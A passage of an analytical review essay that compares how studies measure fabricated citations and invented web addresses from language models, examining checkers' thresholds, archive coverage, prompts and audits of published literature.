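$$S = 60\,t + 20\,a + 20\,y.$$

Here $t$ is the number of words the two titles share divided by the number of distinct words across the two titles, $a$ is the overlap between the author lists, and $y$ is the agreement between the years. A score of 80 or more is a confirmed match, 65 to 79 is a probable match, and anything lower is no match.

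Suppose the closest record is Snow's real 1855 book, *On the Mode of Communication of Cholera*. The two titles share three words ("the", "of" and "cholera") out of 11, so $t$ is 0.27. The matching author and year add 40 points, which brings the total to 56, and the checker correctly flags the reference.

The same formula gives odd results for some other references. The second row below is a real paper cited under a garbled title. *GhostCite*, an audit discussed below, found the citation in a conference paper whose authors had shortened "Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning", along with a long subtitle, to "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR".

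| Reference | Title | Author | Year | Score | Verdict at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, invented title | 0.27 | 1 | 1 | 56 | flagged |
| Kenny and Keane, real paper, garbled title | 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 52 | flagged |
| Snow's real title, credited to the invented Hartwell and Pryce | 1 | 0 | 1 | 80 | accepted |

The invented work scores higher than the real one, so no threshold would accept the real work and reject the invented one. A reference with a real title and the right year also passes, even if every author is wrong.

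### What the threshold trades

A higher threshold catches more invented references. *Hallucination Detector* (Neralla, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar checker on 100 references known to be invented. The title counts for 60% of the checker's score, the authors for 25% and the venue for 15%. It flagged 66 of the references at a threshold of 60 and 94 at a threshold of 80. The additional 28 had titles very close to those of real papers and were caught mostly because their listed authors didn't match, so a checker that compared only titles would have accepted many of them.

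That test contained no sound references, so it can't show how often the higher threshold flags them by mistake, but Naser's data can. At a threshold of 80, the audit flagged 29,028 of 69,557 references, or 41.7%. About 58% of those were probable matches, with scores from 65 to 79. Naser had GPT-4.1-mini search the web for 75 references from each score band. The model judged 71 of the 75 probable matches to be real works, as well as 8 of the 75 references that scored below 65.

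Applying those shares to the whole set, about 60% of the flags fell on real works, and about 17% of the references were invented. This is a rough estimate, since a language model made the judgements and the samples were small, but the flagging error is too large to ignore. Naser treats the published rates as upper bounds for this reason, and describes the main failure as distortion of real references rather than invention.

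Lowering the threshold helps match garbled references, but it doesn't help if the databases have no record of the work. According to *CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026), Crossref may lack preprints, regional journals and older publications, while OpenAlex covers non-English work better but has uneven data. A thesis held only in a university repository can be missing from all of the databases. Even when a database includes a German book, a citation that translates its title into English may share almost no words with the record.

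Searching more databases reduces false flags only if the checker treats one failed search as inconclusive. When Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.1 look up references in three databases, it caught 97% of the bad ones, up from 84% without lookups. But it also wrongly flagged 48% of the sound references, up from 41%, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found nothing.

With ready-made tools, too, catching more problematic references means flagging more sound ones. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five tools on 104 hand-verified references, 33 of them problematic. RefChecker caught 32 problematic references but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones. HalluCiteChecker, which searches only three computer science databases, caught 18 problematic references and flagged 20 sound ones. For both tools, about 47% of flags were correct.

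### Naser's ten models

Naser audited ten small and mid-sized models from seven developers on 101 topics in four fields. Each model answered each prompt three times. The instructions for recalling references were to list at least eight papers and to cite only papers the model was confident existed. Half of these recall prompts were for the most influential papers on a topic, and the other half were for recent advances from 2020 to 2025.

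| | Flagged below 80 | Flagged below 65 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

The published fivefold range, from 11.4% to 56.8%, comes from the first column. The lower threshold gives a range of 9.3% to 23.8% for the same references. Some comparisons hold in both columns. Maverick, the larger Llama 4 model, did better than Scout, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than the version it replaced.

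Rates also differed by field, from 26.6% in language processing and AI to 50.1% in structural engineering, with biomedicine and climate science at around 40%. Naser attributes this to training data, since AI papers are mostly free online and engineering papers mostly aren't. The rate was 74.1% when models were asked for recent work and 55.0% when they were asked for influential older work, and all ten models did worse on recent work.

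Both of those rates are higher than the overall 41.7%, so the overall figure must cover more than those two kinds of prompt. It probably also includes prompts in which the model picked five papers from a supplied list. If a model recalls eight references for every five it copies from the list, and all the copied ones match, the overall rate would be about 40%.

This matters most for GPT-5-mini, which produced only 3,555 references, fewer than half as many as most of the other models. The response counts allow for about 606 list prompts per model, and five picks from each would give 3,030 references. GPT-5-mini's low rate may therefore come largely from copying, so it is weak evidence that the model remembers the literature better than the others.

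Naser also concludes that models fabricate citations only when someone asks for them, because 3,030 control responses contained none. However, the control prompt told the models not to cite any papers. The responses show that the models follow that instruction, but not what they do when a prompt doesn't mention citations.

### Agreement and repetition

Another way to find invented references is to check whether they recur. Naser checked whether several models gave the same title, and whether one model gave it again when asked the same question. At the threshold of 80, 16.5% of titles cited by only one model matched a real work, compared with 87.4% of titles cited by two models and 95.6% of those cited by three or more. When a model was asked the same question three times, 28.6% of references that appeared in only one run matched, compared with 88.9% of those that recurred.

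The reasoning is plausible, since different models can independently learn a real paper that appears many times in the training data, while there are countless ways to invent one. But these figures probably overstate how well the method works. Models that pick from the same supplied list will agree on real papers without remembering any of them. If two models garble the same real title differently, each version counts as a title that only one model cited, and the checker may flag both.

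*GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) supports the basic idea without such lists. It measures repetition on a scale that starts at 0, when a model never gives the same title twice, and approaches 1 when the model keeps giving the same few. GPT-5 scored 0.51 for real references and 0.04 for invented ones. The real references that recurred most were famous papers.

Recurrence is good evidence that a reference exists, but the method is weak at identifying fabrications because an obscure real paper may come up only once. In Naser's data, flagging every reference that failed to recur would have been wrong at least 29% of the time. The method is better suited to deciding which references to look up first.

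### Why *GhostCite* has a wider range

*GhostCite* reports rates of invalid references from 14.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan, across 13 models and 40 fields of computer science. Xu and colleagues checked 400 of the flagged references by hand and confirmed that 392 were invalid, so false flags don't explain the high rates. They also checked 400 accepted references, and all were real. The checker's flags were much less reliable on published papers, where invalid references are rare and only 29% of the flags were correct.

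The choice of models explains much of the range. Four of the five highest rates belong to small models, including ByteDance's UI-TARS, a seven-billion-parameter model built to operate computer screens. Without those four, the range would be 14% to 80%. Grok 4 Fast had the 80% rate overall, and its rate was 100% in artificial intelligence, a field most models handle well. It assembled most of its titles in that field from the example papers in the prompt.

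The prompt was also stricter than Naser's. It demanded exactly 10, 20 or 30 references, forbade an empty list and told the model not to apologise. A model that could recall only four relevant papers had to invent the rest or break the instructions. Asking for 30 references instead of 10 made no consistent difference, but Xu and colleagues didn't test a prompt that let the model stop early.

The rate varied about as much by field as by model. Averaged over all 13 models, it was 28.8% for computation and language and 80.2% for digital libraries. It also rose with the reference's publication year, from 27.6% for 2000 to 98.8% for 2025.

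The top of Naser's range is probably too low, because copied references lower every model's rate. On requests for recent papers, Naser's ten models averaged 74%, well above the 50% average in *GhostCite*.

Two models appear in both audits. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was lower in *GhostCite* (14.2%) than in Naser's audit (28.9%), but Llama 4 Maverick's was higher (45.8% versus 33.5%), so no single correction factor could convert one audit's rates into the other's.

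### Which citation instructions matter

In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) isolated the effect of instructions by changing them for each model while keeping the topics the same. They used 144 questions and four models, which produced 17,443 references. Their checker puts partial matches in a middle category, "unresolved".

| | Claude Sonnet: found | Claude Sonnet: fabricated | GPT-4o: found | GPT-4o: fabricated |
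|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five references | 38% | 16% | 24% | 28% |
| Five references from a recent period | 12% | 35% | 2% | 45% |
| Eight references, arranged by approach | 48% | 16% | 20% | 30% |

The remaining references were unresolved. The team checked 35 of them by hand and found that 16 were fabricated and only four clearly existed, so the true fabrication rates are higher than the table shows.

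Restricting the publication years increased fabrication by far the most. At most 3% of the references fell outside the required period, but many were to papers that don't exist. Asking for more references had mixed effects. Claude Sonnet did better when asked for eight. For a small Qwen model, which had little memorized literature to draw on, the share of references that could be found fell from 9% to 2%.

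In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) generated 36 full academic-style texts with Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot, and checked the references against Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv. Texts written under stricter citation requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references, while those written without such requirements more often contained unsupported conceptual claims.

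Thirty-six documents can reveal only large effects. If 12 of 18 documents with strict prompts contained an invalid reference, compared with 6 of 18 with free prompts, the difference would be 33 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 64. Splitting the documents evenly among the four systems would leave only nine per system, far too few to rank them. Having more references in each document helps less than it seems to, because references in the same document share a topic and a prompt.

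Part of the result is also nearly automatic, since a text with few references has few chances to contain an invalid one. The shift towards unsupported claims is still a useful warning, because a reference checker would pass a document with no references, no matter how much of its text was invented. Zhao and colleagues' larger study supports the claim about strict instructions for limits on publication years, but not for every requirement.

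### How much of the spread is due to the models?

In the most recent of these audits, *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models without web access to supply it. They counted a reference as fabricated if its title matched nothing in four indexes. Rates again varied widely, from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a very small model. The five models released in 2026 had a combined rate of 35.3%.

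This task is harder than listing well-known papers because the reference has to fit a particular sentence. In 50 of the passages, the reference removed from the published paper was itself fabricated, so there may have been no real work to find.

Claude Opus 4.8 also declined to answer 52.1% of the time. Of the references it gave, 21.3% were fabricated, compared with 13.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely declined. As with the short-answer tests, including refusals in the denominator changes which model looks best.

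When a model cited a real paper with a working identifier, the journal and year were nearly always right, but the author list was right only 52% of the time. In most of the wrong lists, the first author was correct and the model had made up the others. Such a reference passes *GhostCite*'s check, which compares only titles, and also passes Naser's if the title and year are right. Across all 26 models, 55% of responses counted as fabricated under the title rule, and 83% were either fabricated or wrong in some detail.

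The studies therefore allow a rough comparison of how far each factor can move a rate when the others stay fixed:

| What changes | What stays the same | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model | *GhostCite*'s prompts and checker | 14% to 95% |
| Field | *GhostCite*'s 13 models and checker | 29% to 80% |
| Limit on publication years | Claude Sonnet, same questions | 16% to 35% |
| Matching threshold | Claude Haiku 4.5, same references | 23% to 57% |
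| Refusals in the denominator | Claude Opus 4.8, same responses | 10% to 21% |

Reported rates vary most by model, and much of that variation comes from model size. Topaz and colleagues found that, for every developer with several model sizes, the smallest model produced the fewest verifiable references. The very wide ranges come from testing tiny models alongside flagship ones. Among models of similar strength, though, the field, the prompt and the matching rule can each matter more than the choice of model. A 20-point gap between two models in one audit is therefore good evidence about those models on that task, provided the checker treats them alike, but the same gap between two audits is almost no evidence about the models.

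GPT-5's fabrication rate differed widely between two audits. *GhostCite* reports a rate of 50.9%. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, which put questions based on orthopaedic guidelines to the default version of ChatGPT-5, found that 195 of 2,736 references (7.1%) were fabricated and fewer than half were entirely correct. The second audit covered a narrow, well-indexed medical field. ChatGPT can also search the web, so some of those references may not have come from memory.

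## Web addresses cited by search tools and deep research agents

A model that can search the web mostly cites pages by their addresses, and a grader can test such a citation by requesting the page. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) did this in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. They tested *search-augmented models*, which answer with the help of a web search, and *deep research agents*, which search and read over many steps, then write a long report with citations. They conclude that 3% to 13% of the cited addresses are hallucinated, meaning that the pages probably never existed.

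### Dead links and the Wayback Machine

To test an address, a program first requests it. If the server returns an error or doesn't respond, the address counts as *non-resolving*. Error 403, "forbidden", is excluded because it usually means that the site blocks automated visitors. The program then looks up each non-resolving address in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages. It labels the address *stale* if a saved copy shows that the page once existed, and otherwise flags it as fabricated.

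Suppose an agent cites a page on a museum's website about John Snow's pump.

| The museum page | Server's reply | Archived copy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| exists | a page loads | not checked | working |
| existed, now deleted | "not found" | yes | stale |
| existed, now deleted, never archived | "not found" | no | invented |
| never existed | "not found" | no | invented |
| never existed, but the site shows its home page instead | a page loads | not checked | working |

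The third row is a false alarm, and in the last row an invented address passes.

Rao and colleagues used two sets of questions. DRBench, also called DeepResearch Bench, has 100 research questions in Chinese and English. Its makers had already collected answers from 23 systems, and Rao and colleagues report on ten of these, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper's total for DRBench is 53,090 web addresses, but the counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269, so the total presumably includes systems missing from the results. ExpertQA has 2,177 questions from experts in 32 fields. Rao and colleagues put these to three models and got 168,021 addresses.

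### One agent accounts for the gap

| System on DRBench | Addresses | Non-resolving | Flagged as invented (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% (1.7–4.4) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% (2.4–4.1) |
| OpenAI's research agent | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% (3.0–4.1) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% (3.7–5.4) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% (3.8–5.9) |
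| GPT-4.1 with search | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% (3.0–7.7) |
| GPT-4.1 mini with search | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% (4.7–10.5) |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% (6.0–11.4) |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% (6.2–11.6) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's research agent | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% (12.7–13.9) |

The two research agents have a pooled rate of 10.7% (10.2–11.2), compared with 4.8% (4.3–5.2) for the eight search-augmented models. The paper reports a p-value below 10⁻⁵¹ for this difference. That p-value is based on thousands of addresses, but the comparison includes only two agents, and Gemini's supplied 73% of their addresses and about 91% of their flags.

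Comparing each agent with its own company's search-augmented models is more informative. Google's agent had a much higher rate than those models (13.3% against 4.7%), while OpenAI's had a lower one (3.5% against about 7.7%). Gemini's agent therefore had a high rate, but these results don't show that deep research as a method raises it. Rao and colleagues note the contrast and suggest that OpenAI's agent may be restricted to citing pages it has visited, but they couldn't check this without access to the system.

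The archive had no copy of any of the about 109 dead addresses from the four search-augmented OpenAI models, so none counted as stale links. Rao and colleagues read this as a sign that these models wrote addresses without taking them from search results. That's plausible, because a model that cites real search results will sometimes cite a page that has since gone offline, and the archive should have saved at least a few of those. But a fault in the archive lookups would produce the same result. The paper excluded three other systems, including Nvidia's research assistant AI-Q, because all their addresses were classified as invented. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, later found that AI-Q's cited pages supported 58.7% of its claims, so the 100% rate of invented addresses can't have been right unless the system had changed completely.

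### Are the rates lower bounds?

Gaps in the archive push up the rates that Rao and colleagues report, because a real page that nobody saved gets flagged as invented once it goes offline. Rao and colleagues call their rates conservative lower bounds, partly because they think gaps can make invented addresses look stale, but an address that never existed will almost never have an archived copy. In a footnote, they concede that the gaps lead to over-counting of inventions, but they still describe the rates as lower bounds.

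How much this matters depends on the archive's coverage $c$, the share of real but dead pages that it has saved. Stale links are the saved part of those pages, so the unsaved part is the stale rate times $(1-c)/c$. Subtracting it leaves the addresses that were really invented:

$$\text{invented} = \text{flagged} - \text{stale} \times \frac{1-c}{c}.$$

| System on DRBench | Stale | Flagged | Invented if $c$ = 90% | Invented if $c$ = 70% | Invented if $c$ = 45% |
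|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's research agent | 5.2% | 13.3% | 12.7% | 11.1% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o with search | 0.0% | 8.8% | 8.8% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1.1% | 4.8% | 4.7% | 4.3% | 3.5% |
| OpenAI's research agent | 6.6% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 0.7% | impossible |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 5.2% | 3.2% | 2.6% | 1.0% | impossible |

"Impossible" means the formula gives a negative rate, so coverage must have been higher for the pages that system cited. The rate for Gemini's agent is well above the rate for OpenAI's wherever both can be calculated, but the low rates could be mostly false alarms.

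*How Much of the Web Is Archived?* (Ainsworth, AlSum and colleagues, 2012), which Rao and colleagues cite, found archived copies of 35% to 90% of addresses, depending on where the sample came from. *Who and What Links to the Internet Archive* (2013) reported that between a quarter and a third of the addresses that people and programs had failed to find in the Wayback Machine were live pages.

The Wayback Machine's coverage of news has probably got worse since. *News outlets like NYT and USA Today are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine* (Lozo, 2026) reports that 23 news organisations now block the archive. Gizmodo reports a Nieman Lab count in which snapshots of 100 major news homepages fell by 87% between the first months of 2025 and the following summer. The count covers homepages, not articles, but gaps in recent news matter here because search tools return that kind of material.

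The best evidence comes from *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026). They ran nearly the same test on the addresses cited in 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Their data also record which addresses the search tool had returned. Of the 3,482 flags, 97% were on addresses the tool had returned, which the model can't have invented. The archive had copies of only 45% of the dead addresses returned by search, and the last column of the table is based on this figure.

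The test flagged 1.9% of the 168,510 addresses that ChatGPT cited. Only 87 of the flagged addresses, or 0.05% of all those cited, did not come from the search tool. In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cited 6,790 addresses, all from its search results, and the test flagged 121. Amani and colleagues still count the flagged addresses as hallucinated citations. I'd call nearly all of them false alarms, or at worst errors in the search tool.

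These chats show that the test can produce far more false alarms than correct flags. But they are ordinary chats, mostly with newer models, so they don't show that Gemini's agent invented few addresses on DRBench. Comparing each cited address with a log of what the system retrieved is a much better test. Hirsch and colleagues do this for open-source agents, but outsiders rarely have the logs of commercial ones.

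### Pages that block the checker

The test can also miss invented addresses, because it doesn't count an address that returns error 403 as dead. In ExpertQA, between 6.6% and 17.0% of each model's addresses returned this error, mostly from academic publishers. Rao and colleagues opened 600 addresses that their checking tool couldn't classify, using an automated browser that loads pages as an ordinary browser does. They judged 89% to be live or blocked and 11% dead. They judged 99.7% of those with error 403 not to be dead.

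But only 16% of the 403 addresses displayed the page. The other 84% led to a paywall or similar barrier, which shows only that the publisher's site is running, so an invented article on a real publisher's site could easily end up in this group.

Other blocked pages push the rate up, because the main test counts error 429, "too many requests", as a dead link, although the audit found 99.1% of those pages live. Reddit limits automated requests so strictly that Rao and colleagues counted all its addresses as live after checking some by hand. This was reasonable, but it greatly affects the rate for GPT-5.1, which drew 18% of its ExpertQA addresses from Reddit. Its non-resolving rate is 8.5% if those addresses count as live and 26.7% if they count as dead. Because there are errors in both directions, the published rates are neither lower nor upper bounds.

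### Differences by field and by number of citations

On ExpertQA, the share of web addresses that did not resolve ranged from 5.4% (4.9–5.9) in business to 11.4% (8.1–14.6) in theology. Individual models varied more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare and medicine. In healthcare and medicine, GPT-5.1 had 7.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 5.3%.

These figures include stale links, so they are not fabrication rates. Rao and colleagues also took the ExpertQA addresses from the search tools' records rather than from the text of the answers. The differences therefore probably reflect dead pages in each company's search index more than addresses the models made up. Rao and colleagues suggest that medical sites often move or remove pages as guidelines change.

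Citing more pages didn't make each citation more reliable. GPT-5.1 cited 46 addresses per question, and 8.5% of them didn't resolve. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited 28, with 9.4% not resolving, and Gemini 2.5 Pro cited 11, with 4.2% not resolving. Rao and colleagues say the relationship is, if anything, inverse, but three models are too few to establish that. On DRBench, OpenAI's agent cited about 41 addresses per question and GPT-4o about four, yet a smaller share of the agent's addresses were flagged. The number of citations does affect how many bad links a reader meets. Gemini's agent averaged 113 addresses per report, so a typical report contained about 15 flagged ones.

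### Letting a model check its own links

Rao and colleagues also released their checker as a free tool, urlhealth, which a model can call while it writes. It is more cautious than the main test. According to its PyPI page, *urlhealth* labels an address "likely hallucinated" only if the server returns error 404, "not found", and the archive has no copy. It labels any other error "unknown".

They gave the tool to three models for 435 of the ExpertQA questions. The models could check addresses, replace bad ones and check again.

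| | Non-resolving without the tool | Non-resolving in final answers | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

All three models got their share of bad links below 1%. In a smaller model, GPT-5-nano, 7.5% of the links in the final answers were still bad because it kept proposing, for up to 14 rounds, addresses that the tool had already flagged.

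The improvement for the larger models is probably real, but its size is doubtful. The paper also reports that only 2.4% of all the addresses GPT-5.1 proposed with the tool available were dead or flagged. If those include addresses the model later dropped, most of the fall from 16.0% happened before any correction. One possible reason is that the figure without the tool covers far more addresses, about 46 per question against 11 with it. A model may also choose links more carefully when they will be checked.

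If the "unknown" links were dead as often as in the browser audit, the true share of dead links in the final answers would be about 1.5% to 3%.

### What a working link leaves unproved

An address test checks only whether a cited page exists, so it can pass a false claim and flag a true one. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of research agents on financial reports, includes an example of each. One report stated that the UK's competition authority closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024. It cited the official case page, which exists but gives the date as 3 November. Another report gave the correct price for a takeover, $35 billion, but cited a page that the researchers could not find online or in the Wayback Machine. Overall, 10% to 20% of the claims in these reports could not be verified from their citations.

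Other studies find much more often that cited pages don't support the claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write reports with citations, fetched each cited page and asked a language model whether the page supported the claim.

| | Links that work | Claims the cited page supports |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 58.8% |
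| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 38.9% |

GPT-5.4 had the best links of these models but some of the weakest support for its claims. In both the GPT-5 and Opus pairs, the newer model did worse on support. The rates of unsupported claims are probably somewhat too high, because the grader counts uncertain cases as unsupported. The software also applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, though the citation may not have been intended to cover them all.

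Support also fell as the models searched more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims dropped from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while nearly all the links kept working. They attribute the drop to information overload. The starting percentages may rest on very few claims, since GPT-5.4's exact figure of 78.6% matches 11 out of 14. But support declined at almost every step for both models, so the downward trend is fairly convincing. Unlike the comparison of agents with search-augmented models, this experiment compares different amounts of searching by the same model.

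An unsupported sentence isn't always invented. Hirsch and colleagues traced unsupported sentences through three open-source research agents to find where each error began. They separated hallucinations, which nothing in the agent's own material supports, from citation mistakes, where the material contains the information but the citation is missing or incomplete. The last column below multiplies the two before it, assuming for simplicity that each unsupported sentence has one error.

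| | Unsupported by its citations | Share of errors that are hallucinations | Hallucinated, as a share of all checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 41.3% | 31% | about 13% |
| MS-Agent | 71.5% | 11% | about 8% |
| TrajectoryKit | 92.9% | 95% | about 88% |

MS-Agent may have hallucinated less than AI-Q, even though it scores much worse on the usual measure. Its final reports sometimes cited the system's internal notes instead of the web pages those notes were based on. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, often attributed invented statistics to real sources.

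The sample was only 20 questions. When Hirsch and colleagues used 50 questions, AI-Q's supported share rose from 58.7% to 64.5%. Their grader chose the same label as people for 76% of 50 sentences. Claims in research reports are generally hard to grade. In *DeepFact* (2026), the best checker judged 83.4% of them correctly, while VeriScore, which relies on search snippets, judged 52.5% correctly.

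## Two audits of references in published papers

Researchers find some of a published paper's references themselves, copy others from earlier papers and take some from language models. Before publishing, they may delete any that a model invented. Fabricated references are therefore far rarer in journals than in a model's raw output, so even a very accurate checker can produce mostly false alarms.

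Two audits from May 2026 tried to measure how many references in published papers are fabricated. One found about 4,000 in three years of biomedical papers. The other estimated about 147,000 for 2025.

### How the Lancet audit checked 97 million references

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published the smaller figure in a letter to The Lancet. They audited 2.47 million papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles, covering January 2023 to mid-February 2026. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), these papers contain 125.6 million references, but they checked only the 97.1 million with a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed gives each article it lists.

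According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), software retrieved the record behind each identifier and scored how closely it resembled the reference in the paper. Filters then removed likely false alarms from the mismatches. The team searched for the remaining references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and counted a reference as fabricated if none of the four had it.

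The screening included a language model to separate fabrications from what the team called "formatting discrepancies such as informally abbreviated titles" (quoted in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*). A similarity score handles such titles badly. The table shows how the process would treat some made-up cases, including the nonexistent study by Hartwell and Pryce.

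| Reference in the paper | Record behind its identifier | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Snow's cholera book, full title | Snow's book | sound |
| Snow's cholera book, title cut to "Commun. of Cholera" | Snow's book | sound, if the language model recognises the title |
| Snow's cholera book, full title | an article on knee surgery | reference error |
| Hartwell and Pryce | an article on knee surgery | fabricated |
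| Hartwell and Pryce | no identifier | not checked |

The audit flagged 4,046 references in 2,810 papers. One paper in 2,828 had at least one flagged reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Of the affected papers, 91% had only one or two flagged references, but a 2025 paper on urinary surgery had 18 among the 30 that were checked.

### Precision when one reference in 24,000 is flagged

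The team estimated the system's precision at 91%, so about 3,680 of the flags were correct and about 360 were wrong. Across 97.1 million references, the system wrongly flagged about one sound reference in 270,000.

If the audit had wrongly flagged one in 10,000 real references (a specificity of 99.99%), it would have produced about 9,700 false flags, more than twice the total it reported. Only about 27% of its flags would have been correct.

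The audit did better than that because a sound reference had to fail several checks in a row before it counted as fabricated. These checks probably also made the audit less sensitive, since an invented title close to a real one may pass. The team estimated precision but not the share of fabrications it caught, so the size of this loss is unknown.

The 91% is also an average over a period when the base rate changed greatly. If the 360 false flags were spread evenly, there would be about 1.5 per 10,000 papers.

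| | Flagged references per 10,000 papers | Left after removing 1.5 false flags | Implied precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 4 | 2.5 | 63% |
| Last quarter of 2025 | 51.3 | 49.8 | 97% |
| Early 2026 | 56.9 | 55.4 | 97% |

On this assumption, more than a third of the flags from 2023 are wrong, and fabrication rose about 22-fold by early 2026 instead of 14-fold. A constant rate of false alarms makes the increase look smaller than it was. The increase would look too large only if false alarms became more common, for example because databases had not yet indexed the newest works.

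Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026) reports that the same team later audited references in physics, chemistry, engineering and computing. The system flagged 1,135 of 21.6 million references with a DOI, or about one in 19,000. Two experts reviewed 400 of the flags and confirmed 85.8%.

### Counting the excess over earlier years

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for the title of each of 111 million references, but avoided deciding which individual references were invented. The references came from four repositories: the preprint servers arXiv and bioRxiv, the social science archive SSRN, and a 10% sample of recent PubMed Central papers.

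A first search of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex left 4.9% of the references unmatched. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then removed entries that weren't academic works, which reduced the share to 2.33%. Extracting the titles again and repeating the search reduced it to 1.54%, or about 1.7 million references. A final search in Google Scholar lowered the number further.

Many of the references still unmatched are real works that no index lists, or titles that the software garbled. But the unmatched share had been fairly stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. Zhao and colleagues treat that earlier level as the method's own error rate and count only what exceeds it:

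$$\text{excess} = (\text{unmatched share now} - \text{unmatched share before}) \times \text{number of references}.$$

If 1.00% of references went unmatched in 2022 and 1.27% in August 2025, for instance, the excess would be 0.27%, or 8,100 in a month with three million references. The published estimates for that August are:

| | Excess share | Excess references in the month |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |
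| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |

Extending the trends to December gives 146,932 for the whole of 2025.

Subtraction lets a fairly crude checker measure a small change, but only if the checker's error rate stays constant and so cancels out. A rise of 0.1 percentage points in the error rate for PubMed Central would explain more than a third of the excess there. Some rise is possible, because papers from 2025 cite newer works than papers from 2022 do, and indexes take time to add new works. Zhao and colleagues report that their sensitivity tests gave very similar results. They also found more unmatched references in arXiv papers whose abstracts showed stronger signs of machine writing, which slow indexing alone wouldn't explain.

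### Why one total is 36 times the other

The larger audit covers three repositories that the Lancet audit left out, but they account for only about a third of the larger audit's August total. The different periods make the gap between the two counts harder to explain, because the larger audit's 146,932 references come from one year and the Lancet audit's 4,046 come from more than three.

Both teams examined PubMed Central. At the Lancet audit's rate for the end of 2025, the archive would gain roughly 340 fabricated references a month. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 for August, about 24 times as many.

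Most of the difference probably comes from which references each team could count. A nonexistent article has no PubMed number of its own, so an invented reference gets one only by mistake, perhaps because a model made up the number or a publisher's software linked the wrong article. The Lancet audit excluded 28.5 million references without an identifier, about 760,000 a month. If 1% of the excluded references in late 2025 were invented, they would account for the whole gap. That seems plausible, but it is inferred from the totals, not measured.

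The Lancet team's later audit may have the same limitation. It checked only references with a DOI, and many of the conference papers and preprints that computer scientists cite have none. It found 25.6 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in physics and 11.1 in computer science, whereas Zhao and colleagues found particularly high rates in computer science.

The larger audit can also miss fabricated references, because it accepts a title that several papers cite even if the work itself can't be found. Xu and colleagues describe such a case, an article on hardware Trojans cited in a 2024 security paper, which appears in Google Scholar only as a citation. They count it as invalid but suspect it may be a real internal document.

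### The hundred citations at NeurIPS

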